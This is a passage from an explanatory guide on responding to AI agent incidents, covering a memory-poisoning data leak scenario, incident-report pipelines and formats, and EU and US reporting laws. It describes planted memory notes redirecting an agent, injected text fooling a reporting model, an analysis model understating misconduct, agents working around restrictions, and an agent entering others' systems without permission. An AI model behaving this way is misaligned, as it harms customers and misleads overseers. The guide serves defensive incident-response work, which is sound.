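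Derived models create a similar problem. Customers may have trained a model further on their own data, or used its answers to train a smaller one. These versions may have inherited the fault, even if their names don't show the connection. The framework lists retracting particular retrained versions among a developer's options, but a developer can do this only if it knows which versions exist and still controls them.

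Poisoned memory survives a restart because the agent reads it back from storage. Restoring an older copy works only if somebody knows when the attacker planted the text, so *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) points to saved versions and logs of every change as the basis for recovery. Even then, deleting the planted note may not be enough, because the agent may have summarised it in another note. The survey cites work on how summaries can make untrusted text look authoritative. An entry that moves from private to shared memory can reach other agents.

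If a system recorded which note influenced which action, responders could quarantine everything derived from the planted text. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes this as a task for future systems, since most current ones focus on detecting or blocking unsafe behaviour. Responders who cannot trace what came from the planted text should keep the whole memory disconnected.

Returning to an earlier model can also bring back a fault that the newer version fixed. The developer should keep a list of known faults for each version and test the old version with current prompts and tools before relying on it. If it is unclear whether going back would help, the responses in *Deployment Corrections* include withdrawing one or more previous versions along with the current one. Backups also need protection, since an agent with administrator rights could delete them. *Compositional Threat Analysis*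 recommends keeping at least one copy offline or under separate administration.

### Two hours with a leaking agent

Suppose the retailer's agent now also answers questions about deliveries. It can read customer records, send emails and save notes to a memory shared with a second agent that handles returns. At 10:00, a customer forwards an email in which the agent listed eleven other people's names, addresses and orders.

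By 10:06, the analyst on duty has found the run in the log and confirmed that the email is genuine. The analyst doesn't know the cause. But nobody can undo a disclosure, and the agent can read every customer's record, so the analyst rates the incident at level 4 and calls the engineer and the incident commander.

At 10:08, the engineer disables the agent's database and email credentials and cuts its internet access. Staff take over urgent chats. The engineer pauses the program instead of restarting it, which preserves its working memory. At 10:12, the commander suspends the deletion of logs and asks the model provider to do the same.

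The engineer then makes the shared memory read-only and, with a colleague, saves the evidence. They export the transcripts and copy the memory and the document store. Then they save the configuration, the email and database logs, and an image of the paused machine. The colleague recomputes each hash, and they finish at 10:40.

Meanwhile, the analyst searches the email system's own log instead of relying on the agent's account of events. By 10:50, the analyst has found 38 emails over five days that contain other customers' data. Legal staff get the number of emails and the time of discovery, because a notification deadline may already be running.

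At 11:00, the analyst sees in the transcripts that the agent retrieved the same saved note before each of the 38 emails. According to the note, staff want delivery replies to include recent orders from the same postcode. The agent had saved it after a customer's message five days earlier. Making the memory read-only stopped the note from spreading, but the returns agent could still read it, so the engineer disconnects that agent from the memory too.

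A manager proposes going back to last month's model and switching everything on again. The commander refuses, because the note would still be there and last month's model is more easily fooled by hidden instructions. A restart at 10:08 would have failed for the same reason, and it might have taken a while for anyone to notice. The agent had leaked data about once every three hours, so a morning without leaks would have looked like a successful repair.

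The security team wants to leave the note in place to learn who planted it. The commander allows this only in a closed copy of the system with invented customers. In that copy, the agent leaks records in 9 of 20 test conversations with the note and in none of 20 without it. The note is very probably a contributing factor, but the test does not rule out a second planted note or explain why the agent had access to strangers' records.

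At 12:00, the agent returns to service, answering only general questions, without memory or access to customer records. The commander keeps its old credentials disabled until the team has checked every entry in the shared memory.

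## Automating internal incident reports

By noon on the day of the leak, the retailer's staff have produced messages, commands, hashes and log searches. Somebody has to turn these into an incident report so that the next shift, the managers and later the investigators know what happened, what is still unknown and who is working on it. Writing the report takes time that responders need for the incident itself. Software can gather most of the material and a model can write a readable draft, but somebody has to check that draft like any other model output.

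### From first alert to closed case

A reporting pipeline is a fixed sequence of steps that turns alerts into a finished report. The table divides each step between rules (ordinary code with fixed conditions), a model and a person.

| Stage | Rules | Model | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect events | Copy every alert, complaint and staff report into one queue, with time and source | Turn free-text complaints into structured fields | Add what no system recorded, such as a phone call |
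| Group alerts | Join alerts that share a system version, a failed check and a time window | Suggest matches between differently worded complaints | Merge or split unclear cases |
| Attach evidence | Fetch transcripts, retrieved documents and tool logs by run number | Point to passages that seem important | Look for what is missing |
| Classify and score | Calculate the severity level from the ratings | Propose a failure mode and ratings, with reasons | Confirm level 2 and above |
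| Draft the report | Fill in times, versions and counts | Write the narrative from the attached evidence | Correct and approve it |
| Route to an owner | Look up the owner and deputy in the inventory | Suggest an owner if there is no entry | Accept the case or hand it over |
| Set deadlines | Count from discovery and page the next person when time runs out | Nothing | Decide whether a legal deadline applies |
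| Update the record | Save each change as a new version | Redraft the summary and list what changed | Approve changes to cause, harm or severity |
| Close the case | Block closure while an action is unfinished | List questions that the report leaves open | Decide to close |

A pipeline that collected only error messages would miss many incidents. *A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that an agent can complete its task but make a mistake along the way, such as inventing a fact. A pipeline can attach evidence only if someone saved it. Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity argues in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026) that forensics on agents fails without a "reproducibility envelope" captured before the incident. He presumably means the model version, settings and inputs that an engineer needs to rerun an event.

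Models cannot read all the logs. The refund agent's transcripts came to 1.2 gigabytes a day in the earlier estimate, or roughly 300 million tokens. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) describes a system that first runs targeted queries on the logs. It matches the results to ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods kept by the US non-profit MITRE, and passes them with similar events to a model, which writes the report. Anything the queries miss cannot appear in the draft, so the report should list the queries and the period they covered.

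Deadlines should run from the time of discovery, because if they ran from the latest edit, every update would give the owner more time. Rules can shorten a deadline when a case moves up a severity level, but only a person should extend one. Similarly, a model may raise the severity level by itself, but only a person should lower it. A mistaken increase wastes a few minutes of somebody's time, while a mistaken decrease can leave a serious case unnoticed until the weekly review.

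Closing a case takes more judgement than most of the earlier stages. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends giving each follow-up action an owner and a deadline and tracking it to completion, and rules can enforce this. But the Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics' *AI Incident Response Plan Form* also has a field for why existing controls did not prevent the incident, and filling it in requires knowing which controls the organisation believed it had.

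### One faulty update, 400 alerts

Suppose the retailer edits the refund agent's system prompt at 09:00 one Monday, and the new text accidentally omits the time limit on returns. By noon, a program that compares refunds with order dates has raised 400 alerts, each for a wrong refund of 40 dollars. The retailer has ten other incidents that month.

| Measure | 400 incidents | One incident |
|---|---|---|
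| Loss per incident | 40 dollars | 16,000 dollars |
| Severity on the earlier scale | Level 1 | Level 2 |
| What happens next | Weekly review | Owner hears the same day |
| Staff time at 15 minutes a case | 100 hours | 15 minutes, plus spot checks |
| Incidents that month | 410 | 11 |

Treating every alert as an incident would therefore delay the response, since no single refund is large enough to reach the owner. It would also distort the statistics. If the retailer had ten incidents again the next month, its count would fall by 98%, and a manager might credit a safety programme for a drop caused by correcting one sentence. Counting the alerts as one incident agrees with the OECD's definition, which covers an "event, circumstance or series of events".

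Grouping can also merge unrelated incidents. Suppose three of the 400 refunds happened before 09:00. The update cannot have caused them, and they might have come from a stolen staff account. A rule that joined all alerts from the same check would hide those three among the other 397. A rule that also required the same prompt version would put them in a separate case. In its editorial guide, the AI Incident Database sensibly asks contributors to add a report to an existing entry if the underlying event is the same, and to send unclear cases to an editor instead of guessing.

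The retailer should store both the number of alerts, which measures the size of an event, and the number of incidents, which measures how often something goes wrong. Software should also recalculate severity whenever an alert is added to a case. Otherwise the case could keep the severity rating of its first 40-dollar refund while the losses grow.

### A report that software can check

A machine-readable report stores each piece of information in a named field so that programs can search, compare and check it. The example below records the leak from the delivery agent as the retailer knew it at 11:05, just after the analyst found the saved note. Some values are made up for this example. The last column gives each field's closest match in the OECD's reporting framework.

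| Field | Example | Closest OECD item |
|---|---|---|
| Case and version | Case 2291, version 4, 11:05 | None |
| Times | First leaking email five days ago; discovered today at 10:00 | Date of first known occurrence (optional) |
| System | Delivery agent, dated model version, system prompt 34 | Name and version (optional) |
| Linked alerts | One customer complaint | None |
| Severity | Level 4, with the rating for each factor and the analyst's name | Severity (mandatory) |
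| Harm | 38 emails with other customers' data; number of people unknown | Harm type (mandatory); quantity (optional) |
| Observed facts | List, each with a link to its evidence | Description and supporting material (both mandatory) |
| Inferences | List, each with the facts it rests on | Relation of the AI system to the incident (mandatory) |
| Unknowns | Why the agent could read strangers' records | Additional information (optional) |
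| Actions | Engineer disabled the agent's credentials at 10:08 | Actions taken (optional) |
| Owner and next deadline | Incident commander; decision on notification by 13:00 | None |
| Authorship | Reporting model and version; approved by the analyst | Submitter (mandatory) |

The fields for facts and inferences need more structure than a table can show. In the file, one of each might look like this:

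```
{
  "observed": {
    "id": "F3",
    "claim": "The agent retrieved note 118 before each of the 38 emails.",
    "evidence": "transcript export 7, lookup list, with file hash",
    "checked_by": "analyst, 11:02"
  },
  "inferred": {
    "id": "I1",
    "claim": "Note 118 contributed to the leak.",
    "rests_on": "F3",
    "confidence": "medium",
    "would_weaken_it": "A copy of the agent without the note also leaks."
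  }
}
```

An observed fact is one that a person can confirm by opening the linked record. Software can check that the record exists and that its hash still matches, but a reader has to check that the record supports the claim. Inferences have to rest on listed facts, so if the analyst later finds that the lookup list was incomplete, a program can flag I1 and every other inference that depends on F3.

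The same distinction applies to what an agent writes about itself. It is an observed fact that Replit's agent wrote that a rollback would not work, but saying the agent was right would be a separate claim.

After the test in the closed copy, version 5 adds the result as a new fact, and the confidence in I1 rises to high. Version 4 stays readable because a later investigator may need to know what the commander knew when they decided to restore part of the service.

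To classify the failure mode, the retailer can use the coalition's categories and fill a gap in them with those of Wang and colleagues, who divide problems inside one agent into reasoning, planning, action, memory and environment. They sort problems between agents into six other categories, including communication, trust and emergent behaviour. The planted note would be a memory problem in this scheme. The report should label the category as an inference and allow "unknown".

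### OECD, ATLAS and CACAO

The OECD designed its AI incident reporting framework so that anyone could report an incident to a public body. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) collected 88 candidate criteria from four existing resources. They kept the ten that appeared in at least three of the resources and added 19 that supply missing detail. Only seven of the 29 are mandatory. The date and the system's name are optional, which is reasonable for a public form because an outsider may know neither. A company reporting on its own system should require both, and the framework permits such additions.

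The framework attaches supporting material to the report as a whole, so a reader cannot tell which document supports which sentence. Its severity scale also differs from the retailer's. The five options, which run from hazard through incident to disaster, depend on harm. The borrowed-password case reached level 3 on the retailer's scale but did no harm, so it would probably count as a hazard under the OECD's definitions. A company that reports in both formats should store both severity values instead of converting one into the other.

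ATLAS is MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In September 2024 MITRE opened a scheme for sharing incidents, and it says anyone can submit one. Colter, Bendelac and colleagues (2024), in *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI*, name four kinds of information that help other defenders: the affected AI artefacts, the affected system and users, the attacker, and how the incident was discovered. They built the format on STIX 2.1, a standard for exchanging information about threats between security tools. According to IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident sharing initiative* (2024), MITRE required few fields to make submission easier.

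The delivery agent's leak fits these groups well, with the customer who sent the misleading message as the possible attacker. For the refund case, the attacker's part would be empty. Liaghati and Baker (2024) explain that MITRE receives incidents under a data sharing agreement and can anonymise them before passing them to a trusted community. The retailer can make anonymising easier by keeping customers' names in the evidence store and out of the report text.

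ATLAS labels also change, so a report should record which release its labels come from. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, count more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques in the latest phase of the project and say that ATLAS now has monthly releases. OASIS's draft *Incident Extension Suite* (2024) explains that the STIX incident object was only a stub for extensions to fill in. Two companies could therefore both export STIX files and still be unable to read each other's incident details.

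*CACAO Security Playbooks Version 2.0*, which OASIS published in November 2023, defines a format for playbooks that software can carry out. Each step can have an owner, a delay, a time limit and a pointer to the step that follows a failure. The retailer could write its 30-minute rule as a step that gives the analyst 1,800,000 milliseconds to explain an alert, followed by a step that disables the payment tool if the time runs out. The playbook's author has to set this limit explicitly because the default is one minute, which is too short for a person.

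CACAO also scores the impact that running a playbook may have on the organisation, from 0 to 100. A playbook that only gathers information might score 1, and one that changes firewall settings would score higher. The retailer could let its pipeline run playbooks below some score and require a person's approval above it. The incident report should name the playbook and its version, and record the result of each step.

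### Errors in the draft, and how to find them

Studies of model-written incident reports support using models to write reports more than to investigate incidents. *DeepFaith* (2026), a paper on reports about long-running cyberattacks, summarises work by Kramer and colleagues. They found that fully automatic summaries often omitted key details and added factual errors, while summaries made with a person involved were more reliable. Error rates will vary with the model, the logs and the type of incident, so each organisation has to measure its own.

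Details missing from a summary are hard to notice because the remaining text still reads well. A summary of the leak could correctly state that the agent emailed customer data and that staff disabled its credentials, but leave out that a second agent reads the same memory. The next shift might then switch that second agent back on. To reduce this risk, every report can include a few compulsory questions, such as whether the harm has stopped, whether anyone outside the organisation is affected, and what else shares the system's data. Each answer needs a link to evidence or the word "unknown".

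A person should also compare a random sample of reports with the raw transcripts, reading each transcript first so that the report does not influence what they notice. If 60 reports contain no serious omission, the true rate could still be around 5%, because a sample of 60 would miss a fault that common about one time in 20. The sample must include cases that the pipeline rated level 1, because reports whose ratings were lowered by an omission will end up there.

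A reporting model may also describe another model's behaviour too kindly, as METR found when an analysis model understated misconduct in the Hugging Face incident. Even one word can do this, such as "mistakenly" in "the agent mistakenly used the password", which is a judgement about intent. The report should state that the agent used the password and list any claim about intent as an inference, with the relevant lines of the agent's reasoning attached. For serious cases, a model from a different developer can read the transcript without seeing the draft and answer the same compulsory questions. A person then resolves any disagreement.

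The organisation also needs test cases with known answers, because two models may make the same mistake. Staff could write a transcript in which an agent notices a restriction, works around it and gives a polite explanation, then check whether the report mentions the restriction. Somebody outside the response team should keep the list of planted cases, and everyone else should treat each case as real until that person confirms it was planted. The pipeline must keep planted cases out of incident statistics and reports to regulators.

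Text in the evidence can manipulate the reporting model. If the customer's message to the delivery agent had ended with a sentence telling automated reviewers that the activity was an approved test, the reporting model might have repeated the claim as fact. The model should therefore have no tools, no internet access and no power to lower a rating or close a case. The page that displays the report should show evidence as plain text, without loading links or images, to block the route that EchoLeak used. Staff can test these defences by adding such a sentence to a planted case and checking whether the rating or wording changes.

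Duplicates appear when the same event is reported through several channels. The retailer might hear of one leak from a customer, its own monitor and its model provider, each using a different name for the system. Before opening a new case, software should search the open cases for the same run, account or system. This works only if each system has the same identifier in the inventory and in every report. Turri (2026) proposes a similar link between government registers of AI systems and incident reports in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*. Counting the cases that staff later merge or split will show whether the grouping rules are too strict or too loose.

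Over-reporting becomes more likely when drafting takes almost no effort. In the earlier detection example, about 18 alerts a day reached a person, and about ten of them were false. If a model wrote a full report on each alert, staff would receive about ten polished reports on harmless events every day. The pipeline should log unconfirmed alerts as short entries and draft a full report only after a person confirms the incident. Staff can check whether this threshold is right by tracking the share of full reports that lead to any action.

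Staff may approve a draft because it looks finished. An organisation can measure this by planting errors in drafts. If reviewers miss 6 of 20, they let through about 30% of errors of that kind. If the model gets an important detail wrong in 10% of its drafts, about 3% of approved reports would then still contain the error. For cases at levels 3 and 4, reviewers should see the evidence and write down their own severity rating before the software shows them the draft.

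### Agents that report their own mistakes

An agent can also report its own errors, and some recent training methods aim to make these reports more honest. *Split Personality Training* (2026) summarises several results from 2025. Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write a separate confession after each main answer. They scored the confession's honesty separately from success on the task, so admitting a shortcut did not lower the model's task score. The method rarely failed to detect misbehaviour. Li and colleagues trained models to admit factual mistakes when answering simple questions, and these models became more willing to reveal hidden goals under adversarial testing.

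Both methods train the same weights that the model uses for its ordinary work, which could make it worse at that work. *Split Personality Training* instead puts the honest reporter in an adapter, a small add-on that stays off while the model works. Training the adapter therefore cannot change how the model normally behaves. The paper presents this as an advantage over the competing methods, but the loss of performance it avoids is a theoretical risk.

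These results make self-reports worth collecting. A confession is easy to check against the logs, so it is enough reason to open a case. But responders should never close a case because the model didn't confess, since it may not have the information it would need to do so. The delivery agent, for example, might have honestly reported only that it followed a saved note.

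## Legal reporting duties and their deadlines

No single law determines whether a company must report an AI incident outside the company. A law may apply because of the type of AI system involved or because of what the system damaged. One incident can trigger several reporting deadlines, and they are not all counted from the same moment.

### Article 73 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has the broadest reporting duty written specifically for AI. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

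Article 73 obliges the provider of a high-risk system to report such an incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and offers it or puts it into service under its own name. It must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The European Commission's consolidated text also sets outer limits, which run from the day the provider or, "where applicable", the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

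| Incident | Latest first report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

A widespread infringement is a breach of EU law protecting individuals that harms, or is likely to harm, people's collective interests in several member states. Summaries often state these deadlines imprecisely. According to the summary above the legal text on the Commission's website, providers must report widespread infringements or deaths immediately. The summary omits the two-day and ten-day limits and doesn't mention critical infrastructure.

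In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems through the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Omnibus did not postpone Chapter IX, which contains the reporting duty in Article 73, so Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* lists that duty as in force since August 2, 2026.

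Article 73 formally applies but has little effect yet. It binds providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk are in Article 6, part of the postponed Section 1. On the most natural reading, nobody owes an Article 73 report in December 2026. No court has ruled on this, so a provider whose system has killed someone would be unwise to rely on that reading.

Some systems may never come under the duty. The Omnibus kept a rule that the Act covers systems already on the market before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design does not change.

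The Omnibus also redirects reports to the Commission's AI Office when the same company or group develops both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it. The deadlines are the same. Exceptions include financial institutions' systems, which stay with national supervisors.

Article 73 also narrows the duty for providers of Annex III systems that have equivalent reporting duties under another EU law. The AI Act requires them to report only infringements of fundamental rights. The Commission's draft guidance gives critical infrastructure under the NIS2 cybersecurity directive as an example, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The Act required the guidance by August 2, 2025, but the Commission didn't open its consultation on a draft, with a reporting template, until September 26.

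### The code of practice for general-purpose models

Developers of the most capable models have a separate duty that already applies. Article 55 of the AI Act tells providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". The draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) expressly leaves this duty out. The deadlines are in the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's code of practice, a voluntary document that developers can sign to show how they comply. Under its Commitment 9, a signatory sends a first report within these limits, counted from when it becomes aware of its model's involvement:

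| Incident involving the model | Latest first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying its own weights out | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

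The signatory then updates its report on an unresolved case at least every four weeks and files a final report within 60 days of resolving it. A developer that has not signed, such as Meta, must still report under Article 55 but has no fixed deadline in days. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026, as The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains.

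An early test of the code came when OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring of 2026. On September 7, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report about the takeover. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the event met the legal definition, since nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running and no published account pointed to a breach of fundamental rights obligations. The Commission did not say when the report arrived or which article OpenAI had filed it under, so outsiders can't tell whether it was on time.

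Hennis, who writes for a firm that sells compliance training, points to a sentence in the code that may explain the filing. In it, signatories recognise that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". He also counts three mentions of near misses in the code, as grounds for reassessing a developer's safety framework, for updating its report on a model and for identifying risks. The developer must take near misses into account, but Commitment 9 does not require it to report them.

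The Commission may want more information than a report provides. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 1, 2026 to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It requires them to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

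The definition covers four kinds of event:

- access to, changes to or theft of a model's weights without authorisation, if death or bodily injury results
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, which in the statute means a single incident involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
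- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke it

Only the last item requires no injury or damage. It comes close to describing the 44 incidents METR catalogued, but few of those would show a materially increased risk of a catastrophe as large as the statute requires.

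New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The legislature amended it in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, but kept a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred. Developers report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois also passed a law in 2026. Its trigger and deadline may differ from California's, so developers should check the enacted text.

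These duties all fall on developers of very large models, so the retailer with the refund agent has no reporting duty under the California or New York laws, however serious the incident.

### Older clocks that also run

Most companies that deploy AI will first face a reporting deadline under a law that doesn't mention AI. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives the organisation responsible for personal data 72 hours from becoming aware of a breach to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the organisation must also tell the people affected without undue delay. Accidental disclosure counts as a breach even if there was no attacker. If the retailer has customers in the EU, the 72 hours for its delivery agent's leak began at about 10:06, when the analyst confirmed it.

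NIS2 covers essential and important organisations in sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing. They must submit an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within one month of that notification.

Banks and other financial firms report incidents under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) instead of NIS2. They must send a first notification within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. If they classify it as major after those 24 hours, they still have four hours from the classification. They must send an intermediate report within 72 hours of the first notification, and a final report within a month of the intermediate one.

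The reporting duties in the Cyber Resilience Act began to apply to manufacturers of digital products on September 11, 2026. Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* lists deadlines of 24 hours for an early warning and 72 hours for a notification. The final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available for an exploited vulnerability, or one month after the notification for a severe incident. A near miss like EchoLeak would not count as actively exploited.

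### What sets off each duty

These laws use four kinds of trigger: actual harm, a risk of harm, a developer's loss of control over a model, and a security breach.

| Rule | Harm done | Risk of harm | Loss of control | Security breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Yes, if serious | No | Only if serious harm follows | Only if serious harm follows |
| Code of practice | Yes, if serious | Tracked, not reported | If the model copies out its weights or carries out a serious cyberattack | Yes, if serious |
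| SB 53 | Catastrophic harm | Deception of the developer that materially raises catastrophic risk | If it causes death or injury | If the weights are involved and death or injury results |
| GDPR | Not needed | Decides whether to notify | Irrelevant | Yes, if personal data is affected |
| NIS2 and DORA | Disruption or loss | NIS2 includes incidents capable of severe disruption | Irrelevant | Yes, if significant or major |

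In Article 73, "reasonable likelihood" refers to the likelihood that the AI system caused the incident. The harm itself must already have happened.

Several of the cases in earlier sections therefore require no report. The wrong refunds cost only the retailer money, and probably too little to count as serious harm to property. The borrowed password did no damage. If the hospital-bed figures that OpenAI's model downloaded contained no personal data, the GDPR would not apply to them either. The clearest gap is the pharmacy chatbot's wrong dose. It was the most severe of the three invented cases, but the AI Act would require no report because nobody was harmed. Replit's deleted database did hold personal data, and losing such data is a breach under the GDPR, so a company subject to that law might have had to report the same deletion within 72 hours.

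Legislators could require reports of near misses. The EU's medical device regulation already counts an incident that "might have led" to a death as serious. If the pharmacy's chatbot were a certified medical device, its manufacturer would have to report the wrong dose.

The wording also leaves room for disagreement about which incidents are serious. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) identifies assessing this threshold uniformly as a key difficulty. Hennis (2026), in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, places the German wiki incident below the threshold, yet OpenAI reported it. Another developer could have made a respectable legal argument for not reporting the same facts. The number of reports each company files would then mostly reflect its legal caution.

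### One incident at a bank

Suppose a bank in Vienna has customers in Austria, Germany and Italy. It uses an agent, built on a rented model, to hold suspicious payments and write to the affected customers. On Tuesday, December 8, 2026, at 09:00, the agent starts blocking ordinary payments. It also sends 400 customers messages that contain other people's account details. Staff confirm both problems at 10:00. At 13:00 the bank classifies the incident as major under DORA, because a critical service has been down for more than two hours and customer data has leaked. It sends its first notification at 16:30.

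| Deadline | Rule | Who reports to whom |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, December 8, 17:00 | DORA, four hours after classification | Bank to its financial supervisor: first notification |
| Without undue delay | GDPR and DORA | Bank to the affected customers |
| Friday, December 11, 10:00 | GDPR, 72 hours after awareness | Bank to the data protection authority |
| Friday, December 11, 16:30 | DORA, 72 hours after the first notification | Bank to its financial supervisor: intermediate report |
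| Saturday, December 26 | Code of practice, 15 days after the developer learns of its model's role | Model developer to the AI Office, if the leak counts as an infringement of fundamental rights obligations |
| Monday, January 11, 2027 | DORA, one month after the intermediate report | Bank to its financial supervisor: final report |

The December 26 deadline assumes that the bank tells the developer about the incident on Friday, December 11. The postponed rules for deployers will eventually require this notice for high-risk systems. Until then, whether the bank has to give it depends on the contract. If the bank never tells the developer, the developer's reporting period may never start.

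The bank has no separate NIS2 deadline. A cloud company that hosts the agent could have one if its own service had a significant incident. SB 53 does not require the developer to report, because nobody was hurt and no model deceived the developer. New York's law is not yet in force on December 8. Article 73 does not apply either, and it would probably not apply to this agent in 2028, since Annex III covers credit scoring but excludes financial fraud detection.

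The result would change if the incident happened in 2028 and the bank's agent also scored loan applicants and revealed their details. The bank built the agent for its own use, so it is the provider. DORA probably counts as an equivalent reporting regime, so under the AI Act the bank would have to report only the infringement of fundamental rights, normally within 15 days. But the leak affects people in Germany and Italy as well as Austria, so the authority might consider the infringement widespread. The bank would then have two days, one fewer than under the GDPR.

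EU law treats banking as a critical sector, but the AI Act requires a disruption to be "serious and irreversible" for reporting. Blocked payments that staff release the same afternoon would probably not qualify, even if thousands of people could not pay their rent that morning.

Every report this bank owes in December concerns data or payments, and none is due because an AI agent caused the incident. The forms may not have a field for the model involved, but the bank should include its name and version so that a supervisor who receives similar reports from other banks can notice a common cause.

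### Notification in the Medicare case

An organization may not learn for months that an AI has accessed its system. On June 18, 2026, for example, an OpenAI model gained access to a system of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on September 10, 84 days after the access. In October, the company said its response had not been good enough.

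Between 44 and 74 of those days passed before OpenAI learned of the access, depending on the exact date in August. Only better monitoring could have shortened that period, since reporting deadlines run from awareness, discovery or a decision by the company. A deadline could have shortened the remaining 10 to 40 days. A 72-hour limit would have required notice by early September at the latest. Under a 15-day limit, notice on September 10 would have been on time if OpenAI had learned of the access on August 26 or later.

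But probably none of these deadlines would have helped Australia. The European duties require reports to European authorities, and SB 53 would have required a report to California only if the incident had caused an injury or materially increased catastrophic risk. For data breaches, the GDPR puts the duty to notify on the organisation responsible for the data, and Australia's Privacy Act puts it on the organisation that holds the data, which in a case like this is the victim. Only the company whose model gained access knew about it, and these laws do not require that company to tell the data's holder.

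The voluntary US practices of October 2026 call for developers to notify those they harm. A short binding version could require a developer that finds its model has entered someone else's system without permission to tell the owner within, say, 72 hours. The duty could apply even if the developer can't show any damage, because the owner is usually in the best position to find out what was damaged.

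### Early notice or a fuller report

People who want short deadlines can point to the long delays in Manifold's ledger. During a delay, other organisations may be exposed to the same agent or flaw, and the victim may delete its logs. A company also has reasons to wait that are unrelated to the investigation, such as a product launch or a share sale.

One argument for later reports is that people know little about an incident on the first day. A report written in the first hour of the delivery agent's leak might have named the model as the cause instead of the saved note. Early reports also take time from the few people who understand the system. If companies had to send every odd transcript to an authority within a day, the authority's staff would have the same trouble with false alarms as the companies' own reviewers, and companies might learn to send as little as possible.

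Most of this conflict disappears when the law lets a company report an incident before explaining it. Article 73 allows an incomplete first report, the GDPR lets a company supply details in phases, and NIS2, DORA and the code of practice all have several reporting stages. A useful first notice needs to cover only what happened, when, who may be affected, whether it has stopped, and whom to call. Article 73 gives market surveillance authorities seven days from receiving a notification to take appropriate measures, which is a good reason to notify them before the 15-day deadline.

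When a reporting period starts matters as much as how long it lasts. New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, so a slow decision delays the deadline. DORA partly addresses this with a limit of 24 hours from awareness, but a firm that classifies an incident late still gets four hours from classification. Legislators who want fast reports should start the clock at the first credible evidence of an incident and let companies withdraw reports that turn out to be wrong.

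In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR's notification deadline from 72 hours to 96, requiring notification only for high-risk breaches, and creating one portal for reports under several laws. The Council has since agreed its position on this simplification package, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). The 72-hour deadline remains the law until the Council and the European Parliament adopt a final text. A single portal would save the bank in Vienna more work than an extra day would.

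The United States has no general federal duty to report AI incidents, but proposals for binding national rules have been pending since the summer of 2026. Uuk summarises a Financial Times report that the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centres. Their win may help these proposals, but the president would still have to sign them or Congress would have to override his veto. A reporting duty can work without a public agency that investigates incidents, so the two can be decided separately.

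The most practical question for developers about any federal bill is whether it replaces the state laws. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of the state's if the federal rule is substantially equivalent or stricter. If a federal rule were weaker and did not override state law, developers would have to file both federal and state reports.

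## Reconstructing the event and its contributing factors

The first report on an incident can leave the cause open, but the organisation cannot trust a repair until someone has found it. In root cause analysis, investigators first use records to establish what happened. They ask why the model produced its output later, because "the model made a mistake" fits almost any set of facts.

### Working back from the harm

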